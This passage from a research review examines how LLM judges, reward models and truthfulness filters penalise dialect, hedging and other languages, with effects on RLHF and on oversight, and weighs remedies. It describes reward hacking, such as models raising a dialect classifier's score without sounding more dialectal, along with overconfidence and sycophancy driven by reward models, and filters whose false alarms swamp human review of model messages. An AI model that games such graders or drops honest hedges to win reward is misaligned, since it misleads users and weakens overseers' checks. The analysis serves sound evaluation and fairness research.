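where q is the score the answer deserves, m is the middling default, and w is how much of the answer's quality the grader can detect. Unfamiliar wording lowers w, and the gap between a good and a poor answer shrinks in proportion. A judge that compares two answers has no middling score to fall back on, so familiarity itself may decide the close cases, which would fit M-Prometheus's preference for predictable answers.

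The medical probes' AUROC fell as the register's perplexity rose, which also fits the idea that unfamiliar wording weakens discrimination. But four registers are too few to establish a relationship, and perplexity clearly isn't the only factor. In all 16 combinations of model and register, the probes did at least as well on questions about rare diseases as on questions about common ones, although models have presumably read less about rare diseases.

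### Information missing from the score

Mishra's team also compared the probe with the model's own answer to the yes/no question, measured as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Here the model acts as an LLM judge without a reference, so the comparison shows whether its activations hold information about truth that is missing from its score.

In the two Gemma models, the probe's AUROC was 0.05 and 0.04 higher than that of the model's own answer, averaged over the registers. In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, the difference was at most 0.01. On clinical notes, the model's own answer did slightly better than the textbook-trained probe in all four models. The probe also had the advantage of training on hundreds of labelled medical answers, while asking the model a yes/no question required none.

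How a developer turns the model's output into a score made a larger difference. When the team instead measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, AUROC was 0.06 to 0.11 lower than the probe's. When they used the uncertainty of the generated words, it was 0.13 to 0.31 lower, and for Llama 3 8B the result was worse than guessing. A model can therefore contain information about truth that its score doesn't reflect, but in the two larger models most of what the probe found was already in the probability of "yes". A judge that reports only its verdict discards that probability, so users can't tell a narrow "no" from a confident one.

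## Effects on honesty training, fairness and oversight

A grader's errors matter when someone uses its scores to train a model, reject a writer's claims or decide which model outputs a person should check.

### What a wording bonus does in training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets it out, training maximizes

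average reward − β · KL(p, p₀),

where p₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities, p for the trained model's, KL for a measure of the distance between them, and β for the strength of the penalty. For any prompt, the best possible p gives an answer y with reward r(y) a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in register, and the reward model gives the Standard English version a bonus b. Training then multiplies the odds of the standard version by exp(b/β). For b = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this factor is e², or about 7.4. A model that answered in dialect half the time before training would do so about 12% of the time afterward.

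Even raters without a strong prejudice can produce a bonus of 0.5. Under the usual assumption about how rewards relate to choices, a bonus of that size means raters pick the standard version 62% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, derive the same multiplier for another possible bias, the effect of stressful work on raters. In their example, the reward difference grows by 0.12 when raters choose one response 53% of the time instead of 50%. That would multiply the odds by 1.6 at β = 0.25 and by 3.3 at β = 0.1.

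The effect can also compound, because some developers train in rounds and measure drift from the latest model instead of the original. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same theoretical optimum as one round with a penalty of β/k, so two rounds would increase 7.4 to 55. In its experiments, though, training in rounds gave better results on the true objective than lowering β, so real training doesn't follow the formula exactly.

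Now let g be the reward gap between a true and a false answer in the same register. If the bonus b is larger than g, a false answer in Standard English outscores a true one in dialect. This needn't make the model less truthful, because a true answer in Standard English outscores both. If the starting model is equally accurate in both registers, it learns to give true answers in Standard English, and the odds of a true answer rise by a factor of exp(g/β) with or without the bonus.

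The bonus does harm when no true answer is available in standard wording. This can easily happen when a developer samples only a few answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The table assumes that half of the sampled answers are true, that half are in Standard English whether or not they are true, and that b is larger than g.

| Answers sampled | Chance of keeping a true one, no bonus | Chance of keeping a true one, with bonus |
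|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 94% | 74% |
| 16 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

With 16 samples, a true answer in Standard English nearly always turns up and the damage mostly disappears.

These results are theoretical and assume a fixed reward model, training that reaches the optimum, and the same bonus for every topic. The last assumption is doubtful, since Yang found that the effect of dialect questions on reward models changes sign from topic to topic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove, without assuming a constant bonus, that a trait becomes more common exactly when the starting model's answers with that trait have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than its answers without it. The starting model also limits how much training can reduce a trait. If 1% of its answers are in dialect, that share can fall by at most one percentage point.

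### Evidence from trained models

No study seems to have trained a model on a reward known to favour a particular dialect and then measured whether its answers became less true. The closest test concerns a different bias, agreement with the user. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues used a reward model to score 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the mistaken responses had a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses then made mistakes more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. So a biased reward can make answers less true, at least when the trait it favours is an error. A bias towards standard wording is a milder case because true answers can also use standard wording.

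The evidence that training changes register is better. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten families of open models through each stage of training after the initial one. They wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English and measured how far the replies moved towards the user's variety. A score of 0 means that the replies ignore the user's variety, and 1 means that they differ from replies to Standard English users as much as the requests differ from Standard English requests.

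The base version of OLMo-2-7B scored 0.171 for British spelling. Its score fell to 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and to 0.058 after preference training. For African American English, the base version scored only 0.022, and the score was close to zero after fine-tuning. Preference training therefore had almost no dialect left to remove, so the main cause of standard replies must come before that stage. The model could still write in the dialect when asked, using its features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default. Formal English was the exception to the general decline, as replies to formal requests stayed formal at every stage.

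Kou and colleagues also looked for preferences that the replies didn't reveal. They took pairs of replies with the same content, one matching the user's variety and one in Standard English, and measured how each training step changed their probabilities. In all ten families, preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English), by an average of 0.020 nats per word-piece. Accumulated over a 100-piece reply, that would be a factor of about 7. This difference is between varieties, so it is not an estimate of b.

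This result appears in all ten families only when the analysis adjusts for length and for how likely each reply already was. Without that adjustment, it reverses for OLMo-2-32B. The team also hadn't registered this test in advance. The registered statistical model found an effect in the same direction in nine families, but it was statistically clear in only two. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same contrast, so it isn't specific to training on preferences.

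In their most useful experiment, the team retrained OLMo-2-1B with extra preference pairs in which the preferred reply was a dialect version of the rejected one. Adding up to 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on dialect features outside the added data. With 60,000, a third of all pairs, the score on those features rose by an average of 0.043, and the model also began to use dialect in replies to prompts in Standard English. Preference data can therefore change a model's register, but in this small model it took a very large amount of added data.

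Ordinary preference data contain little dialect. In the data for OLMo-2-7B, dialect detectors flagged only 0.81% of prompts. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audited 21 public datasets used after initial training and found that all of them favour American forms over British ones. The American share was 76% overall and 81% in preference, reward and safety data. These figures measure only how often each form appears. A reward model cannot learn which spelling to prefer from a pair in which both answers use American spelling.

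Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, met a related problem when training models to write in Australian, Indian and Northern British English. A classifier that detects dialect features supplied 80% of the reward, and two measures of how well the meaning was preserved supplied the rest. They compared three training methods, including GRPO, which samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO achieved the highest feature score in all three model families, but people and an LLM judge rated its output the least dialectal of the three. One answer meant to be Northern British used "me" for "my" in the phrase "align with me core values".

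The human ratings are weak evidence. They covered 25 prompts and one model, with two raters per variety, and in the three-way comparison the raters agreed with each other no more than 40% of the time. A separate count of dialect markers is more convincing. Qwen3-8B's output had 2.34 markers per 1,000 word-pieces before GRPO and 0.87 after. The pattern was similar for Llama but mixed for Gemma. Training raised the classifier's score without making the text more recognizably dialectal. A truthfulness score that partly reflects wording could fail in the same way, because a model can raise it by changing its style. Fein and colleagues warn more generally that reward models that favour the style of certain model families can push training towards "familiar" phrasing instead of quality.

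### Penalties for expressing doubt

Honesty training should teach a model to say when it is unsure, and a grader that marks down phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" discourages this.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with EMBER, a benchmark built from 2,000 answers to factual questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o added an expression of doubt or confidence to each, and annotators corrected any that sounded unnatural. Five LLM judges then marked the answers using the reference answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers originally written by GPT-4.

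| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain | Correct answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain | Wrong answers accepted, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

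Much of this is a score shift, since four of the five judges accepted fewer hedged answers, whether right or wrong. The fifth, GPT-4-turbo, slightly favoured hedged answers. Hedging also made GPT-4o worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the gap between its acceptance rates for the two shrank from 75 to 62 points. The penalties were smaller on another 1,000 answers, written by Microsoft's New Bing, where GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers fell from 88.9% to 82.3%.

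The human markers didn't reject the stronger hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", though a strict marker might reasonably reject some of them. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, although with 100 answers in each group the test could have missed a difference of a few points.

If acceptance by GPT-4o served as the reward, a model would never gain by hedging. Let q be the probability that its answer is right. From the rates in the table, its chance of acceptance is

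0.179 + 0.748q for a plain answer,
0.114 + 0.623q for a hedged one.

The plain answer scores higher whatever the probability q that the answer is right, by 6.5 points when it is certainly wrong and 19 points when it is certainly right. A model that maximizes this reward will state a guess with a 50% chance of being right as confidently as a fact. Its accuracy needn't change, but users will no longer be able to tell from its wording how likely an answer is to be right.

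Wording can distort comparisons between models in the same way. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. When only GPT-4o's answers contained hedges, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the penalty isn't universal. After repairing their templates, Datta and Baitalik found no penalty when judges graded single answers, but judges choosing between two correct answers almost always preferred the assertive one. The study used easier questions and milder hedges. The difference between grading single answers and comparing pairs matters for training because reward models usually learn from pairs.

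Reward models seem to have a similar preference. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to identical responses and found that reward models consistently favoured high confidence, whether or not the response was good. It proposes this preference as an explanation for why models become overconfident after RLHF. Penalising length to correct a different bias could make overconfidence worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such a penalty removes hedges in particular, because they add words without adding content. Accuracy fell in its experiment with a length penalty, but it didn't test whether the loss of hedges was the reason.

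### Unequal errors for equally truthful writers

A modest shift in scores can greatly change how often a grader rejects true claims. In this invented example, a platform rejects any claim that scores below 0.5, and dialect lowers every score by 0.08. Writers who use dialect and writers who don't are equally truthful. Within each group, the scores of true claims and of false claims each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12.

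| | Standard English writers | Dialect writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of true claims | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| True claims rejected | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Average score of false claims | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| False claims accepted | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy if half of all claims are true | 95.2% | 91.6% |

Accuracy differs by less than 4 points, but the grader rejects true claims from dialect writers more than three times as often as those from Standard English writers. Cumulative penalties widen the gap. If the platform suspends anyone with three rejections in 20 posts, and the errors are independent, then among writers who post only true claims it will suspend about 7% of those who use Standard English and about 64% of those who use dialect.

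A lower threshold for dialect would correct this shift, but it would not help if the grader separated true claims from false ones less well in dialect. If dialect scores averaged 0.62 for true claims and 0.38 for false ones, both error rates for dialect writers would be 15.9%, and moving the threshold would lower one only by raising the other.

Wrongly judging what someone has said and giving them poor service are different harms that need different measurements. If a student loses marks for a correct answer or a person's true post is removed, the relevant measure is the rate of false rejections in each group. Poor service, such as a chatbot giving someone a worse answer than it would give a Standard English speaker, is measured by the accuracy of the answers for each dialect used in the questions. This can happen even if the user's own words were never graded, because the harm can come from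 a reward model that helped train the chatbot.

Mire and colleagues measured reward gaps and steering towards Standard English, which mainly affect how well a system serves its users. They also describe a third harm, which they call representational. It occurs when a system treats a community's language as deficient, and it can happen even if every answer is accurate. They cite interviews in which speakers of African American English described the frustration of switching to a more standard style in advance to get better results from such systems.

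Poor service is harder to notice and complain about than a removed post, because a user who gets a mediocre answer can't see the better one.

### When a task calls for Standard English

Some tasks legitimately require standard wording. An encyclopaedia has a house style, a language exam tests the standard variety, and safety instructions must be clear to readers from many places. Some dialect speakers prefer standard replies from a machine. Mire and colleagues report that dialect speakers in a study by Finch and colleagues also rated the chatbot that used African American English as less suited to its role.

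These are good reasons to score wording, but not to include it in a score for truth. An examiner in a language exam can deduct marks for non-standard grammar without marking a correct date as wrong. If a single number covers both, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a false claim or an informal style, and the developer has chosen a value for b without knowing it. With separate scores, an encyclopaedia's editors could enforce their house style while a fact-checker ignores style.

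Wording and truthfulness are hardest to separate when the wording makes a claim ambiguous. If a dosage instruction has two readings and one is dangerous, a grader should mark it down whatever the register. But the intended readers must find it ambiguous too. A sentence that is clear to everyone who speaks the dialect isn't ambiguous just because the grader misreads it.

Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers to decide which variety a chatbot should use, and Painter and colleagues argue that people should at least be able to choose a reply in their own variety. If the reward used to train a chatbot favors replies in the standard variety, speakers don't get to make that choice.

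### Error rates beyond the validation set

Before relying on a filter, a developer usually measures its error rate on a sample of labelled texts. That figure is an average over the registers in the sample,

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …,

where each w is a register's share of the texts and each e is the filter's error rate in it. Suppose a filter misses 2% of false claims in Standard English and 12% in other registers. If 99% of the false claims in the sample are in Standard English, the measured rate is 2.1%. If the share in actual use is 70%, the filter misses 5.0%, although nothing about it has changed.

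A large sample doesn't solve this if few of its texts are in the relevant register. If the sample includes 50 false claims in dialect and the filter catches all of them, the true miss rate in dialect could still be as high as 5.8% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such claims with no misses.

Zhou and colleagues found a 43-point gap in acceptance rates between languages, which shows that accuracy on pairs of answers can't replace this check. Setting a threshold for each language would still require a separate check on mixed-language text.

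Language models write text that ordinary validation samples hardly cover, such as terse notes for their own later use, messages to other models, and reasoning that can switch between languages. No study seems to have measured a truthfulness filter's error rate on such text, but related results give reason for caution. The truth probe that Mishra and colleagues trained on textbook prose did much worse on clinical shorthand, and Yin's judges were less consistent on mixed-language text than on English.

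False alarms can weaken oversight as much as missed problems. Suppose a model writes 10,000 messages a day, and a team can review 100 of the messages a filter flags. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the false alarms alone take up all the team's review time. If the model's messages become terser and the rate rises to 5%, there are 500 false alarms a day, and the team can review at most a fifth of the flagged messages. A real problem that the filter flags is then likely to go unread.

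A model's register can also change after the developer has validated the filter. The models that Kou's team followed changed how they wrote from one training stage to the next, so an error rate measured before a training run may not hold after it. The risk is greater if the filter's score was part of the reward, because training then favours text that the filter overrates. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite simulations by Gao and colleagues in which a model's score from the reward model it was trained on kept rising after its score from a larger, more reliable reward model had begun to fall. A developer in that position needs a sample of the model's current output, labelled by someone who didn't rely on the filter.

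## Ways to make graders less sensitive to wording

The easiest remedy is to tell the grader to ignore style, but when Jadhav and colleagues did this, their judges still gave informal essays lower scores. Other remedies change the text before grading, retrain the grader, or change how people use its scores.

### Rewording or translating before grading

A developer can convert dialect to Standard English, or translate other languages into English, so that the grader receives only wording it handles well. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested translation with two small models from 2024. The models received 190 claims in each of four languages. Each claim came with a fact-checking article from which GPT-4o-mini had removed the verdict. GPT-4o-mini also translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English.

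| Claims | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation closed 71% of Llama's gap to English in Greek and 53% in Romanian, but only about 35% of Qwen's in either language. Shah attributes part of the remaining gap to context lost in translation. The English claims are not translations of the others, though, so they may be easier.

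A bigger problem is that the data contain no true claims. Shah counts a verdict as correct only if it is "Refuted", so a model that refuted everything would score 100%. Translation may have helped the models recognize false claims, or it may just have made them more likely to answer "Refuted". It is also unclear how Shah counted the verdicts, because Llama's German score corresponds to 134 of the 190 claims, but only 109 of the German claims have the label "Refuted".

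A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the translator. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested judges that can read images on the same items translated by three models. One judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, was right 68.8% of the time with the best translator and 58.1% with the weakest. For languages with plenty of text, translation seems fairly safe. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that a judge gave responses about the same scores in the original language and in English translation, except in Zulu, where they differed somewhat. The comparison doesn't show which set of scores was right.

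Converting a dialect to the standard variety carries similar risks. *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) converts Greek dialects by applying up to 14 spelling rules and then prompting a language model to complete the conversion. The prompt has to tell the model to keep any word that the standard variety also uses, because models tend to replace such words needlessly. In *ViDia2Std* (2026), converting Vietnamese dialect to the standard generally improved later translation into English, but sometimes the translation was much worse than one made directly from the dialect, even when the conversion was perfect.

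Rewriting can also erase a hedge. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models paraphrase chest X-ray reports repeatedly. "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". If the patient has no fluid, the first statement is still defensible, but the last is false. A grader that correctly rejects the last version is judging a claim the radiologist never made. Similarly, if a rewriter misreads a dialect, the grader sees only the misreading, written in clean Standard English.

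A rough calculation shows how accurate the rewriter has to be. Suppose a grader is right about a share A of claims in Standard English and a smaller share D in dialect, and that the rewriter reverses the truth of a share ε of the claims. Accuracy after rewriting is

(1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A),

so rewriting helps only if ε is below (A − D)/(2A − 1). With A = 90% and D = 86%, the limit is 5%. Many of the dialect effects that researchers have measured are smaller than 4 points, which leaves even less room for error.

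### Training on varied registers

Lucas and colleagues retrained their ten fake-news classifiers on dialect text, with and without Standard English, and tested them on the 50 dialects. The table shows F1 scores for six of them.

| Detector | Trained on Standard English only | Trained on dialects only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.3% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| XLM-R | 83.3% | 85.4% | 79.7% |
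| mDeBERTa | 97.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| BERT-Large | 97.2% | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| BiGRU | 96.1% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| dEFEND | 94.8% | 88.6% | 87.5% |

Dialect-only training lowered the ten detectors' scores by an average of 0.2 points, because all three older networks got worse. Lucas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that dialect training repairs catastrophic failures. RoBERTa did gain almost 10 points, but even that gain is hard to interpret, because elsewhere the paper gives 87.3% as RoBERTa's score on Standard English text, not on dialect.

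Lucas and colleagues advise leaving Standard English out of the training data, but they tested only on dialect text, so their results can't show how this would affect Standard English writers. Dialect training also changed the balance of errors. The reported false-alarm rate rose from the Standard English baseline by 4.7 points with dialect-only training and by 11.3 points with training on both, largely because of dEFEND. The paper's other rates seem to have their labels reversed, and if these do too, the extra errors are missed falsehoods.

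Training on a mix of registers looked better for the medical probes that Mishra's team built. These probes gained more on the other registers than they lost on textbook prose.

Another approach is to penalize a grader during training whenever it scores two wordings of the same text differently. For K versions of a text, the quantity to minimize becomes

prediction error + λ · Var(s₁, …, s_K),

where s₁ to s_K are the scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The danger is that a grader can satisfy the penalty by giving everything similar scores, whether true or false.

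Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores and tested it on their reworded benchmark items. The table compares this model with one that had ordinary training.

| Category | Original items, ordinary training | Original items, paraphrase training | Reworded items, ordinary training | Reworded items, paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
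| Harder chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The loss from rewording shrank in every category, and on harder chat it fell by about half, from 16.6 points to 8.7. On safety, though, the new model did worse on both the original and the reworded items, and the loss shrank only because accuracy fell further on the originals. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applied the method to reward models that rate a robot's progress on a task, adding a variance penalty, and improved both consistency and accuracy. Averaging the scores of several paraphrases without retraining helped less and required an extra query for each paraphrase. Neither study tested dialect.

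### Fairness training and side-by-side comparison

Training a grader to treat single texts fairly may not make it fair when it compares two. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a Standard English version. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated the Standard English versions more favourably even when they saw each tweet alone, and the difference generally grew when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%.

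The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each African American English tweet the rating it had given the Standard English version in isolation. This reduced the difference between the two versions' ratings for half of the traits when tweets were rated in isolation, but when they were rated side by side, it reduced the difference for four traits and increased it for eight. It is unclear which traits improved in isolation, because the paper's introduction lists articulation and intelligence among the successes, but according to its results section both got worse.

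The training used only isolated ratings, which may be why it failed to carry over. A prompt asking for fair ratings reduced the bias in many cases, including in side-by-side comparisons, but its effect varied with the phrasing and from run to run.

These ratings concern stereotypes, not truth. A truthfulness grader can be trained on the correct label for both versions, which is a better target than its own verdict on the Standard English version because that verdict may be wrong. The study's main lesson for truthfulness graders is to train and test them on pairs if they will judge pairs.

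### Reference answers and single claims

No study seems to have graded the same dialect answers with and without a reference answer to see whether the reference reduces the effect of dialect. There is reason to expect some benefit, because Guerra and colleagues found that a reference roughly doubled the gap between a judge's ratings of correct and wrong answers. With a wider gap, wording would have to shift a rating further to change the verdict.

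However, a reference has to cover the ways people might express the answer. Feng and colleagues point out that judges given only a reference mark down correct answers that it omits. A reference that lists "eggplant" should also list "aubergine" and any dialect words for the same thing.

Splitting a text into single claims is also untested against changes of register. It might help, because the splitting software usually writes each claim as a plain declarative sentence, which removes much of the original style. But this is also a kind of rewriting and has the same risks. *MedScore* (2025) lists dropped conditions and modifiers among the errors to look for. For example, "The drug is safe unless you are pregnant" could become "The drug is safe." According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, the evidence on splitting is mixed, and none of the work surveyed offers a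 criterion that guarantees the pieces preserve the truth of the whole.

Serious splitting errors may be uncommon in practice. *VetScore* (2026) checked 120 passages of veterinary advice and found problems in 11, including five slight changes of meaning. Correcting the faulty splits changed the final scores by only 0.07 on average. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) guards against splitting errors by scoring the evidence for each piece again in light of the full claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) does so by instructing the splitting model to keep every name, number and reporting verb, and by checking for 27 words such as "said" and "suggested". That list contains only standard spellings, so the check would probably miss "sayin'".

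Splitting a text into claims can also magnify a difference between registers if the text passes only when every claim does. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of true claims in Standard English and 6% in dialect, and that its errors are independent. A text with ten claims, all true, then fails 18% of the time in Standard English and 46% of the time in dialect. Reporting the share of claims that pass avoids this magnification.

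### Separate thresholds

A separate threshold for each register corrects a score shift but not a loss of discrimination.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that shifting each language's scores by a fixed amount, which is equivalent to giving each language its own threshold, reduces the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. At that rate, a 43-point gap would shrink to about 17 points. Part of the remaining gap exists because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others. The effect of language also varies from item to item, which accounts for 18.8% of the variation in scores after centring.

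Separate thresholds also give people a way to cheat. Zhou's team put Hindi content inside an English frame, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of the resulting prompts as English. The grader they tested gives English text lower scores, so its English threshold was lower. Applying that threshold to the mixed prompts raised acceptance from 50% to 75%. Dialects would be harder to tell apart than English and Hindi, and many speakers switch between a dialect and the standard language within one message.

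The threshold for passing a text should be based on error rates on labelled claims. Setting it so that the same share of texts passes in every register works for paired texts, because their content is the same. For ordinary posts, this method assumes that every group makes the same proportion of true claims. Leaving the dialect's name out of the judge's prompt is also safer, because Kondapally and colleagues found that naming it often increased bias in side-by-side ratings.

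### Several judges

Using several judges reduces random error but leaves any bias they share. If q is the score an answer deserves, B the shared bias and e₁ to e_m the judges' individual errors, the average score is

q + B + (e₁ + … + e_m)/m.

The last term shrinks as m grows, but B does not. Suppose a true claim deserves a score of 0.56, the threshold is 0.50, and every judge subtracts 0.08 for dialect. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, a single judge accepts the claim 42% of the time. The average of 20 judges accepts it only 19% of the time, so a larger panel makes the wrong verdict more likely.

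Judges from different companies often share biases. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges, from Google, Anthropic and Meta, strongly preferred text with markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points) to plain text with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Language bias overlaps less. Nearly all of Zhou's eight graders scored Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic generously, but some pairs of graders showed almost no correlation across the full set of languages. A mixed panel would therefore cancel part of the bias, but not where it is largest.

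One judge can also vote on several versions of the same answer. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B translate questions and answers into other languages, judge each version as correct or incorrect, and take the majority verdict. Accuracy fell from 58.6% to 49.0% on one test and from 67.0% to 50.4% on another, about the same as guessing. On the other four tests it rose by about one point. A majority vote improves on a single verdict only if most of the verdicts are more accurate than chance, and this small model may have done no better than chance in some languages.

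It worked better to show the judge its conflicting verdicts and reasons and then ask it to decide again. Accuracy rose on all six tests, reaching 63.4% and 72.9% on the two where voting had failed. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained 2 to 3 points on each of the two tests they were given. The method uses four extra language versions and up to three rounds, so one answer can require a dozen or more judgments. Fu and Lu caution that a judge can be consistent and still wrong. No one seems to have tried the method with dialects.

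### Asking speakers of the dialect

People who know the dialect can correct both kinds of failure, but their time is limited, so a developer has to decide which texts to send them. The grader's low confidence is a poor signal, since most of the false alarms Lucas's team found came with very high confidence. A verdict that changes when only the wording changes may be a better signal. Yin suggests sending such cases to a second judge, but a developer could also send them to a person.

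Having a person review every answer on which the verdicts disagree could take a lot of work. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), the judge Jev gave the same verdict in Yoruba as in English on 77.5% of the answers to a set of exam questions. At that rate, a person would have to review 225 of every 1,000 Yoruba answers. This would still miss any answer that Jev got wrong in both languages.

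Dialect speakers can explain what a sentence means, and a fact-checker who doesn't speak the dialect can then check the claim. In Li and de Wynter's study of Cornish English, speakers often disagreed about quality. Asking them about meaning reduces this problem because the question is narrower.

Researchers often skip human checks of LLM judges where those checks would be most useful. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings…* (2026) searched a large archive of computational linguistics papers and found 650 that mention LLM judges. Only 33 of them used a judge to evaluate text in a multilingual or low-resource setting. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or an answer key in at least one language, two checked only its consistency, and eight didn't check it at all. Some checks covered only some of the languages. For example, one team built a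 judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Fifteen of the papers relied on a single family of models.

The review makes four recommendations:

- Validate the judge in every language where it will be used.
- Have people evaluate at least a sample, and record who they are and how well they know the language.
- Check whether a method that doesn't use an LLM would work as well.
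- Consider culture and subject matter as well as language.

The first two apply directly to dialects. The third needs more care, because a simple method such as exact matching can be stricter about wording than an LLM judge. The review's search terms didn't include "dialect" or "variety", so its counts are weak evidence of how often researchers validate judges on dialects.

### Choosing a remedy

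Auditing a grader with true and false claims in both registers shows whether unusual wording shifts its scores, makes it worse at telling true claims from false ones, or both. A developer can then proceed as follows.

1. Make sure the effect comes from the register. Compare it with the effect of a paraphrase in Standard English, and test the grader on single texts or pairs, whichever it will judge in use.
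2. If scores shift but the gap between true and false claims stays the same, set a separate threshold for each register, or compare only answers in the same register. If software can't identify the register reliably, train the grader on paired texts instead.
3. If the gap narrows, try rewording the dialect claims before grading. Keep this step if the gap recovers and speakers confirm that the rewrites preserve names, numbers, negations and hedges.
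4. If rewording fails, add a reference answer where one exists, switch to a stronger model, or train the grader on labelled true and false claims in the dialect. Until one of these works, refer the claims to people who know the dialect.
5. If the audit finds both problems, restore discrimination first. Rewording and retraining both change the scores, so any threshold set beforehand would be out of date.
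6. Repeat the audit on new texts in both registers, and look at the errors in each. A smaller difference between registers isn't enough, since Wu's reward model achieved that on safety items while becoming less accurate on both versions.
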